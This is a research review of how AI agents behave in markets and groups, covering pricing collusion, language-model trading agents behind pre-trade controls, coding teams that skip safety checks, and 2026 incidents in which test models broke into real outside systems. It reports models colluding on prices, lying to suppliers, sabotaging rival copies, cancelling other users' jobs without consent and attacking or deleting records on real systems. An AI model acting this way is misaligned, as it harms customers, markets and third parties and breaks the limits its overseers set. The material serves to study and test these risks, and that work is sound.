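The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how a station's margin, its price minus its costs, changed after it adopted the software.

Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. Software that merely forecast demand better or saved on staff should have helped a station with no rival nearby as well. In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors, and then looked separately at markets with exactly two stations:

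| Stations using the software | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | 28% increase |

A trial with one adopter is more realistic than most pre-deployment tests, because it involves real customers and a real competitor who can respond. It would still have found nothing, because that competitor would not have been using the software. Each station could have passed such a trial, yet margins in the market would have risen once both adopted it.

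The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, most of which occurred around the time the software became widely available. They may therefore have put some stations in the wrong group.

Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. A station might buy it because its local market is changing, and that change might raise margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which affect a station but are less likely to depend on its local market. This works only if headquarters changed nothing else about pricing at the same time.

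The margins also can't be used to determine what the software was doing. It may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may have followed simple rules that happen to soften competition. Clark and Ershov (2023), who coauthored the study, also discuss whether a software supplier might become the hub through which its customers coordinate. The contrast between one adopter and two supports the case for interaction tests under any of these explanations, but only learned punishment would confirm the laboratory results.

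### Language models as price setters

Unlike Q-learning programs, which begin with no knowledge of markets, a language model has already learned about pricing from its training text, so it may not need hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents built on language models set prices in a repeated market. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

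*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested a setting closer to trading, in which language models acted as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers both post prices. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and their tendency to collude varied by model.

These results make a certificate harder to keep up to date. If a model's tendency to collude depends on its version and its instructions, a firm that upgrades the model or rewrites a sentence of the prompt may have made a material change, even if the agent still does the same job. A result for one model is also weak evidence about its successor, which might be better at detecting chances to cooperate or less likely to take them. Broader tests of how language-model agents cooperate have the same problem.

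### Doubts about the laboratory results

Learning took a long time in the experiments. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting, which would take eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Dou and colleagues' speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, that would take from under six hours to 19 months.

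Firms can shorten the learning time by training their programs in a simulator, where a session of Calvano and colleagues' experiment takes a few seconds. But coordination is specific to each pair, so a program that has learned to collude with a simulated rival must still adapt to a real one. The learning time is therefore a good reason to doubt that simple Q-learning programs collude in shops today. It is a weaker reason for doubt in fast financial markets, or for programs that learn more efficiently.

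The markets were also small and simple. The average profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. It dropped below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random, and punishments became mild enough that cheating was often profitable. Dou and colleagues likewise found less collusion with more speculators. Dozens of algorithms may trade a busy share, with designs that differ far more than those in either experiment. Calvano and colleagues list the diversity of real algorithms among the questions they left open.

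Other changes mattered less than one might expect. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71%, and with random swings in demand it stayed at 70% or more. The size of the gain depends on the settings, but a large gain does not require one particular combination of them.

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the literature, reports that several authors doubted algorithms could learn or communicate well enough to collude in real markets and complained about the lack of field evidence. The petrol-station study has since provided some field evidence, and language models have weakened the doubts about communication. No comparable field study has yet shown trading algorithms colluding in a real financial market.

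### What a pre-deployment test would need

The choice of partner matters most in these tests. A program should be tested against a copy of itself, because two firms may buy the same product, and against the other kinds of program it is likely to encounter. A rival that never responds provides a baseline. If prices are competitive against that rival but high against the copy, the difference comes from the interaction. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten firms with one program each make 45 pairs.

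The test must also run long enough for the programs to adapt to each other. In Calvano and colleagues' re-matching experiment, this took tens of thousands of rounds, so a test of a few hundred rounds would have recorded only the initial drop. If a program keeps learning after deployment, the tester has to leave learning on and wait until behaviour settles. This could be expensive with a language model if each decision has to be paid for.

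Average prices or profits are not enough to identify collusion, because a high price may reflect high costs or poor learning. The tester should also force one program to cut its price or trade more aggressively, and watch how the other responds over the following rounds. The tester can also repeat the run with past prices hidden. If the excess profit disappears, as it did for Dou and colleagues, the program was probably using those prices to support the collusion.

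All of this requires a competitive benchmark. In an artificial market, the tester can calculate one from the costs and demand they chose. In a real market, costs and demand are uncertain, and a mistake in estimating costs can make competitive prices look collusive or hide collusion. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain suspect algorithms and test them in a replica of the industry, which nobody can do with human managers. The authority would need the programs of at least two firms, in the versions that had been trading with each other.

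## Language-model traders tested behind pre-trade controls

In 2026, American brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Robinhood (2026), which has nearly 28 million customers, opened its trading platform to customers' own agents on 27 May, at first only for shares. The agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds. The customer can disconnect the agent by tapping a button.

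An agent can simulate an order to see any warnings, place it and cancel it (Robinhood, *Trading with your agent*). By the autumn, Robinhood was asking customers to approve each trade by default (Robinhood, *Put institutional power to work*), but an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer tells it to (Robinhood, *Agentic Trading overview*). Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the agents and that customers bear all the risk of their orders.

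The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, mostly as experiments. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the number at more than 150,000 by September.

Other brokers give agents less freedom. At Interactive Brokers, which connected accounts to the AI model Claude at the start of June, an agent only drafts instructions, and the client must review and submit every order (Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*). A third broker, Public, offers agents that carry out a customer's stated instructions, and its terms require the customer to monitor the agents and act to limit losses. Customer approval is a useful safeguard only if the customer reads the order, and the Citigroup trader in 2022 clicked through hundreds of warnings without reading them all.

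The US market access rule still requires the broker to check every order, but the broker's other duties are less clear. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC had required limits on order size, whether a customer's use of an outside agent changed the broker's obligations, and whether the SEC had studied the risk of many agents trading in the same direction. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

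FINRA's oversight report for 2027 is more specific, according to Almazora. It suggests that firms keep detailed logs of what agents do, make clear who can shut them down, and give them no access to trading or payment systems. These suggestions seem to be about agents that firms use in their own work, since an agent without access to trading systems could not trade for Robinhood's customers.

### The simulated market and its gates

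A broker that accepts customers' agents needs to know how they trade and how its own checks affect their trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a simulated order book, using two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The market has one security and one account under test, and a program supplies everything else. The program keeps orders for ten lots (units of the security) at each of three prices on both sides of the order book, replaces them every second, and sends small random orders that trade against the book. The models' sessions also included a withdrawal of orders, a trend reversal or a sudden price jump.

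Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its unfilled orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker while never holding or owing more than 30 lots.

Some sessions added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct to the model's instructions. The researchers also varied the pre-trade controls, which they call gates:

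- With no gate, only a limit on the account's overall position applied.
- The per-order gate also rejected an order for more than twice the usual quantity at the best price, an order that would put the agent's orders at a third price on the same side, and an order that would trade with one of the agent's own.
- The aggregate gate added a cap on the agent's total unfilled orders on each side, also at twice the usual quantity.

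The per-order gate would reject a single order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. The aggregate gate would stop the series after the second order.

After each session, four surveillance rules screened the orders for suspicious conduct. Three covered patterns resembling spoofing, and the fourth covered self-matches, in which the agent is both buyer and seller.

### What the two models did

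Haiku traded in 1,440 sessions and Sonnet in 240. Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task, where Sonnet bought nearly all of the 40 lots and Haiku about 60%. Every alert in the study was a self-match during market making. In the table, two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, averaged over the sessions.

| Model and instructions | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Two-sided fills (lots) |
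|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

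A self-match can happen by accident. Suppose an agent has an unfilled order to sell at 1,001, the price rises, and the agent sends an order to buy at 1,002 without cancelling the first. If its own offer is the lowest, it buys from itself. Nobody's holdings change, but the trade adds to the reported volume and can mislead other traders. Sonnet probably self-matched because it failed to keep track of its earlier orders, though the study did not try to establish intent. An isolated test can find this kind of fault, because the fault doesn't depend on how other traders respond.

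The aggregate gate stopped the self-matches but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%, averaged over sessions with and without the reminder. Of the 89 orders it rejected, 63 would have put Sonnet's orders at a third price, 16 would have been self-matches, and nine exceeded the aggregate cap. The self-match check, which prevented the alerts, therefore probably did not cause most of Sonnet's lost trading. A broker concerned only about self-matches could keep that check and let agents quote at more prices.

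The reminder cut Sonnet's rate of alerts without a detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its fills by about a fifth with no detectable benefit. A broker therefore can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another, even when the same company makes both.

### Why zero alerts do not establish compliance

The gate rejects every order that would trade with one of the agent's own orders, so the self-match detector has no self-trades to flag. Sonnet kept sending such orders, and the gate rejected 16 of them. The lack of alerts shows that the gate worked, but not that the agent had stopped making the mistake.

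The same problem affects rules about quantity. If a gate caps an agent's unfilled orders below the quantity that triggers a detector's alert, the detector can never raise an alert. In this study, the cap was twice the usual quantity at the best price, and an alert required at least three times that quantity. When the usual quantity was ten lots, the agent could have at most 20 lots waiting, while an alert required 30. Nandi and colleagues confirmed this with a simple program that split a large quantity into small orders. It set off the alert in all 40 sessions without the cap and in none with it.

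Citigroup had a similar problem a year before the mistaken sale. In May 2021, a disabled control in its order router sent no alerts. In both cases, anyone looking only at the number of alerts would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A tester can avoid this mistake by running the agent with the gate switched off, which is safe in a simulator. The tester should also record every order the agent attempts and the gate's reason for any rejection, and apply the surveillance rules to rejected orders as well as accepted ones. A certificate based only on gated sessions covers the agent and the gate together, so a change to either should require a new test.

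### Detection, prevention and cost

Nandi and colleagues measure detection, prevention and cost separately. Detection is the share of sessions with an alert. Prevention is how much a control reduces a trader's gains from moving the price. Cost covers lost trading, worse prices and false alerts. A control can do well on one measure and badly on another.

The researchers measured prevention by running each strategy twice with the same random events, once with quotes that responded to the order book and once with quotes that did not. The difference in the trader's final wealth between the two runs is the gain from the price response. Some legitimate market-making programs also gained, one of them more than the manipulative programs did, so a gain doesn't prove manipulation.

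How much a cap prevents depends on how prices respond. In one version of the simulator, the background quotes moved by two ticks when the imbalance between buy and sell orders passed a threshold. The background orders came to 30 lots on each side. An agent at the cap could add 20 lots to the buying side, which makes the imbalance

(50 − 30) / (50 + 30) = 0.25

With a threshold of 0.4, the quotes did not move and the cap removed the order-splitting program's entire gain, but with a threshold of 0.2, the quotes moved and the cap removed none of it. The cap kept the alert count at zero in both cases, so nobody could tell from the count whether the cap had prevented anything.

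The researchers chose these thresholds themselves. They also estimated a price response from only one day of 2012 data on five Nasdaq shares. When they checked this estimate in ABIDES, the simulator Balch and colleagues used, displaying six times the usual quantity moved the price no further than displaying the usual quantity. If real markets behave like ABIDES, a cap on large displays prevents less than these simulations suggest.

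The harm controls do to a trading program is also easy to misjudge. The aggregate cap cut one patient market-making program's trading by 31% without a detectable change in its profit, so lost volume can overstate the harm. A short test can also understate it. One set of tests combined the aggregate gate with a throttle that rejected new orders once cancellations exceeded 90% of the orders accepted in the previous half-hour. A large market-making program lost about 14% of its volume in 12-minute sessions and 75% in one-hour sessions, because the throttle kept rejecting its new orders.

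Automated searches found trading patterns that none of the conduct rules flagged. A machine-learning detector caught those patterns, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of the legitimate large market maker. A broker that relied on the detector would have to investigate many innocent customers or risk staff ignoring the alerts.

No other trader in these sessions adapted to the agent. The background quotes either ignored its orders or moved by a fixed rule, so the study is closer to an isolated test than to a market of competing agents. Making the quotes follow the rule made no detectable difference to either model's alerts or fills in market making, but Haiku completed three percentage points less of its purchase. This suggests that the isolated-test error is small for these tasks, but a rival agent might exploit a predictable market maker in ways that a fixed rule cannot. The sample is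 also narrow, with two models from one company, one wording of each instruction and only 30 Sonnet sessions in each row of the table.

### Published designs and the reaction to a false headline

Many people who build trading agents start from published academic designs, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 of these designs and rated how well each could foresee a crash, react to a shock, contain its losses, recover afterwards and resist attacks. Twelve received no credit on at least one of the first four measures.

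None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Such a halt matters because the model may be slow in a fast market or may itself be at fault. Seven designs had published code, none of which enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a limit on losses) outside the model.

The published code also could not send orders to a market, so anyone who uses it for real trading has to add a connection and can add limits there. The broker's own checks would apply as well. This makes the missing controls less alarming, though a hobbyist who copies a design may not realise that it lacks them. The ratings also involve judgement, and those based on the papers matched those based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases.

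To estimate the harm, Wang and Saxena gave three language models from different developers shares in one company and showed them a false headline. All three sold all their shares. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cost Emulex, an American technology company, $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

The researchers then used these decisions to drive hundreds of agents in a simulated market. With 400 agents, one false headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The American limit up-limit down pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline, perhaps because its 15-second wait is too long when all the orders arrive at once. In a separate experiment without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash as large as the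 one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. A loss limit that stops an agent from trading reduces the selling, but one that sells the agent's holdings as the price falls can add to it, as ordinary stop orders do.

The simulation probably exaggerates how similar real customers' agents are. Robinhood's customers give their agents different instructions and hold different shares, and those who keep the default setting must approve each sale. But agents built on a few models and reading the same news may still react similarly. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that market-wide risk depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how agents are connected and controlled.

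A test of one agent would have shown it selling all its shares after the headline, which may be a reasonable response for a single investor. A pre-trade control might also have allowed the sale, because the customer owned the shares and the order was not unusually large. To predict the crash, a tester would need to know how many other agents held the same share and read the same news. The customer and the model's developer cannot see this, but a broker can at least count how many of its customers' agents hold a share and how many have started to sell it.

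## Tests of AI agents in groups and marketplaces

Besides trading, AI agents write software together, share calendars and bargain on behalf of their users. Researchers have begun to measure whether how an agent behaves on its own predicts what happens when agents interact.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compares two ways of distributing prompts among groups of nine agents. Each agent chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Every prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in 24 groups and different for each agent in another 24. The full set of prompts was identical in both cases, so testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed a difference between the two cases.

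With OpenAI's model Sol, agents chose the option labelled A about equally often in both cases, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But groups with a shared number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. A likely reason is that copies of one model make the same choice when they read the same prompt. For example, if a third of the numbers lead an agent to avoid option A, about three of the nine agents in a group with different numbers would avoid it, whereas all nine or none would in a group with a shared number.

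Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, all began sending requests many times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Teams of coding agents that skipped safety checks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form unsafe systems, even when they all work for the same owner towards the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and teams on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

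One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to catch 27 of them to reach 95%, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up, and the researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

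The other programming task was a news recommender. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to choose between accuracy and views. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all copies of one model. The manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

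Teams produced less safe programs than single agents on average, but the size of the gap was hard to predict. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent did. On the news task, their gap was 3 points. For the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point on the sepsis task and 14 points on the news task. A developer who used the gap on one task to predict the gap on the other would have been badly wrong.

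Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. To check this, they had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to quote evidence from the transcript for each behaviour it recorded. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done the check.

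Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers statistically adjusted for the three behaviours, the gap shrank by 84%, to about 4 points, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because while the researchers assigned team structures at random, the agents determined which runs included a test or a fix. Those runs may have differed in other ways.

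The explanation fits the news task less well. The same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap there, and this result was not statistically significant. Agents on that task rarely noticed any harm, whether or not they tested the program.

The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. The table shows the change in the safety score compared with an ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

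| Change | Sepsis task (points) | News task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Having a safety lead worked well on the sepsis task but had no significant effect on the news task. The specification helped a little on both tasks, apparently by making coders more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy, though it did not fully close the gap on the news task.

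Group chat helped some models but not others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling each of the eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, perhaps because each could still leave the shared duty to the others.

Teams also wrote business proposals for ten consulting clients, some of whom wanted unethical help, such as evading sanctions. A language model graded the ethics of each proposal. Scores differed clearly between single agents and teams for Claude Opus 4.1, and in some conditions for Opus 4.7. The differences were smaller for the other models. An independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's.

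These failures resemble Citigroup's in 2022. The bank had tested each of its trading systems separately but not how orders passed between them. A company that owns every agent in a team can avoid this gap in testing by testing the agents together.

### One agent for each user

Testing a whole team is harder when its agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements, a team in which each user had their own agent and a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

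In the scenarios, users competed for a shared resource, so nobody could satisfy every request in full. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with team agents that could message one another.

| Setting | What users share | Measure of group outcome | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget for using an AI model | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
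| Software release | Machines that check code before a deadline | Value of the fixes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Personal assistants | A group food order or trip booking | Whether the final order respects one user's special request | About twice the team's rate | – |

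The coordinator is a demanding standard because it reads every request in one place, and competing companies would probably not give one agent that much access. In the computing setting, the researchers also tested a solo agent whose user had no competitors, which is closer to an isolated test. Teams of eight or sixteen scored below both the solo agent and the coordinator.

Part of the problem was that information was spread among the agents. In the clinic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trailed its coordinator by about 36 points when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, but by only 4 points when they arrived in one call. By contrast, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts they needed but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

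In the computing setting, many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. The OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs where agents did this usually had better group results, so a tester who looked only at those results would have rewarded agents for overriding other users.

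Letting agents message each other did not always help. Without messages, the computing teams achieved almost nothing, with Opus 5 teams reaching 7% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and about 70% with them.

Different settings also needed different remedies. A team lead improved results in the computing setting, but giving a lead sole control of the final order hardly helped the personal assistants. Their main problem was timing: another agent had nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often not received it before ordering. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The order included the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the same cases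 were rerun without the rule.

Like a pre-trade control, the rule works even if the platform does not know how each agent was built. In the clinic, stricter instructions alone raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too.

### Buying, selling and competing

In a marketplace, an agent also has to decide whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

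They judged the market by consumer welfare, which is the value each customer received minus the price paid, added up across all customers. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $10 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers valued this at twice the average price, or $20. Paying $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating would therefore give a welfare of $11, but paying $8 at one without it would give −$8.

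When the market showed agents the three businesses that best matched the request, the strongest models came close to the best possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made their choices even worse. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, whatever the quality of its offer. A test can easily miss this bias, because it appeared only when offers arrived one after another. When agents saw three identical businesses in a list of search results, the strongest models chose about evenly among them.

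A tester could find the bias with scripted offers, without any other agents. Its effect on a market is harder to predict, because businesses would have a reason to answer faster instead of cutting prices. The experiment could not show how far businesses would go in competing on speed, because its businesses did not learn from past sales. Most of the models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to compare offers before choosing.

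In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. In a competitive version, the Arena, models from different developers run rival businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

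Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor. A test of one model could reveal such a lie, since it requires only a supplier to negotiate with, but could not reveal a cartel. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 later set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. A developer looking only at profit would have seen an improvement. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had found no deception or power-seeking by that earlier model, but it earned less than its predecessors when working alone and also did worse in the Arena.

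### Whether more capable models do better in groups

A model's ordinary test scores do not seem to predict its behaviour in a group, so developers probably cannot use them to avoid much of this work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared eight models' general capability, measured by how people rated their answers, with how well ten copies of each model worked together over 20 rounds. The correlation was 0.16, close to zero. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%.

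But eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. A correlation of 0.16 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models negotiated supply contracts with each other. More capable models created more value and were less likely to accept a contract that left them worse off. The models reached agreement 99% of the time, but took about three rounds where economic theory predicts just over one. They achieved 95% of the possible value ignoring the cost of delay, but 66% when it was included, compared with 96% for ideal bargainers.

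In Anthropic's experiments, more capable models also did better, though unevenly. In one experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

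In another experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without being told about the others. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling each other's accounts. Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Testing a single agent alone would have missed the sabotage because the agent would have had no rivals.

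*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging tests of agents by their predictive validity, meaning how well a test's ranking of models matches their ranking in new conditions. Group tests should have to meet this standard too. The sepsis and news tasks used the same team structure and models, yet the model with the largest gap on one task had the smallest on the other.

### Groups that did better than single agents

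Working in a group can also improve results. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks, groups succeeded 52% of the time and single agents 29%. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects and share their findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, whereas agents working separately found 21.

Much of that difference came from how the comparison was set up. The group used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere, while the separate agents were told to search only certain parts of the code. Within those parts, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per unit of computation. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both was still worthwhile. *PACE* (2026) raises the same concern about other studies that report gains from groups, because many do not compare the groups with separate agents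 given equal resources.

Groups also sometimes behaved more safely. On the sepsis task, teams with a safety lead and a written specification caught more cases on average than an ordinary single agent. They did about as well as a single agent given a safety reminder, which is the fairest comparison. This suggests that the added instructions accounted for much of the improvement, and that a well-organised team can keep that benefit.

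### How closely the tests resemble real groups

Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model. Copies may crowd onto the same option more than a mixed group would, but they may also coordinate more easily. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, for instance, at first lost most of their coordination when paired with unfamiliar partners. Outside the laboratory, a customer's agent and a shop's agent will often come from different developers, as in the Vending-Bench Arena.

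Five models can be combined into a team of nine agents in 715 ways, not counting changes to the agents' roles or instructions, and each test is expensive. Running teams of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

The researchers also chose situations in which trouble was likely. Srinivasan and colleagues used programming tasks on which an earlier study had found a gap, and Paliskara and colleagues built scenarios with conflicting requests. This is a sensible way to study causes and remedies, but the size of the gaps does not show how often teams fail in ordinary use.

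Most experiments also ended within hours, and no real patient or customer lost anything. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep promises, while most of these agents had no reputation to protect. Longer tests might therefore show more cooperation, or give agents time to learn to collude.

### Multi-agent tests in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The multi-agent results in these cards often measure performance. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists managing several agents among its capability tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a group of agents scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, compared with 83.7% for one agent. These scores can help a customer decide whether a group is worth the cost, but a group could search better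 while checking less for harm. Anthropic published its experiments on sabotage and group decisions separately, in August.

Standards for such tests are still missing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

OpenAI added a safety test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in how a model behaves on its own task. But Paliskara and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of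 harm from a multi-agent system, where other agents can give a model both ideas and the means to carry them out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that used attack methods other agents had posted on a shared message board. The foundation knew of no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the swarm. To test for this, a developer would need to show the model such a post and see whether it uses the method, ignores it or alerts a person.

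## AI test environments that were connected to the real world

A developer testing how a model treats other people's computer systems needs an environment that looks real but cannot affect anyone outside it. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

Most of these tests were cybersecurity exercises called capture the flag. The tester describes a fictional organisation, gives the model a target machine and asks it to retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. Testers usually turn off the safeguards that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the model's full abilities.

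### Four cybersecurity tests at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions did not specify which systems each model was allowed to attack. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

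The incidents involved seven runs, in each of which a single copy of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | As a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | As real, but part of the exercise |
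| Internal research model | Gained access to an unrelated outside system | As a copy of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon the task | As part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as simulated. After a fuller analysis, it judged that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and by pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

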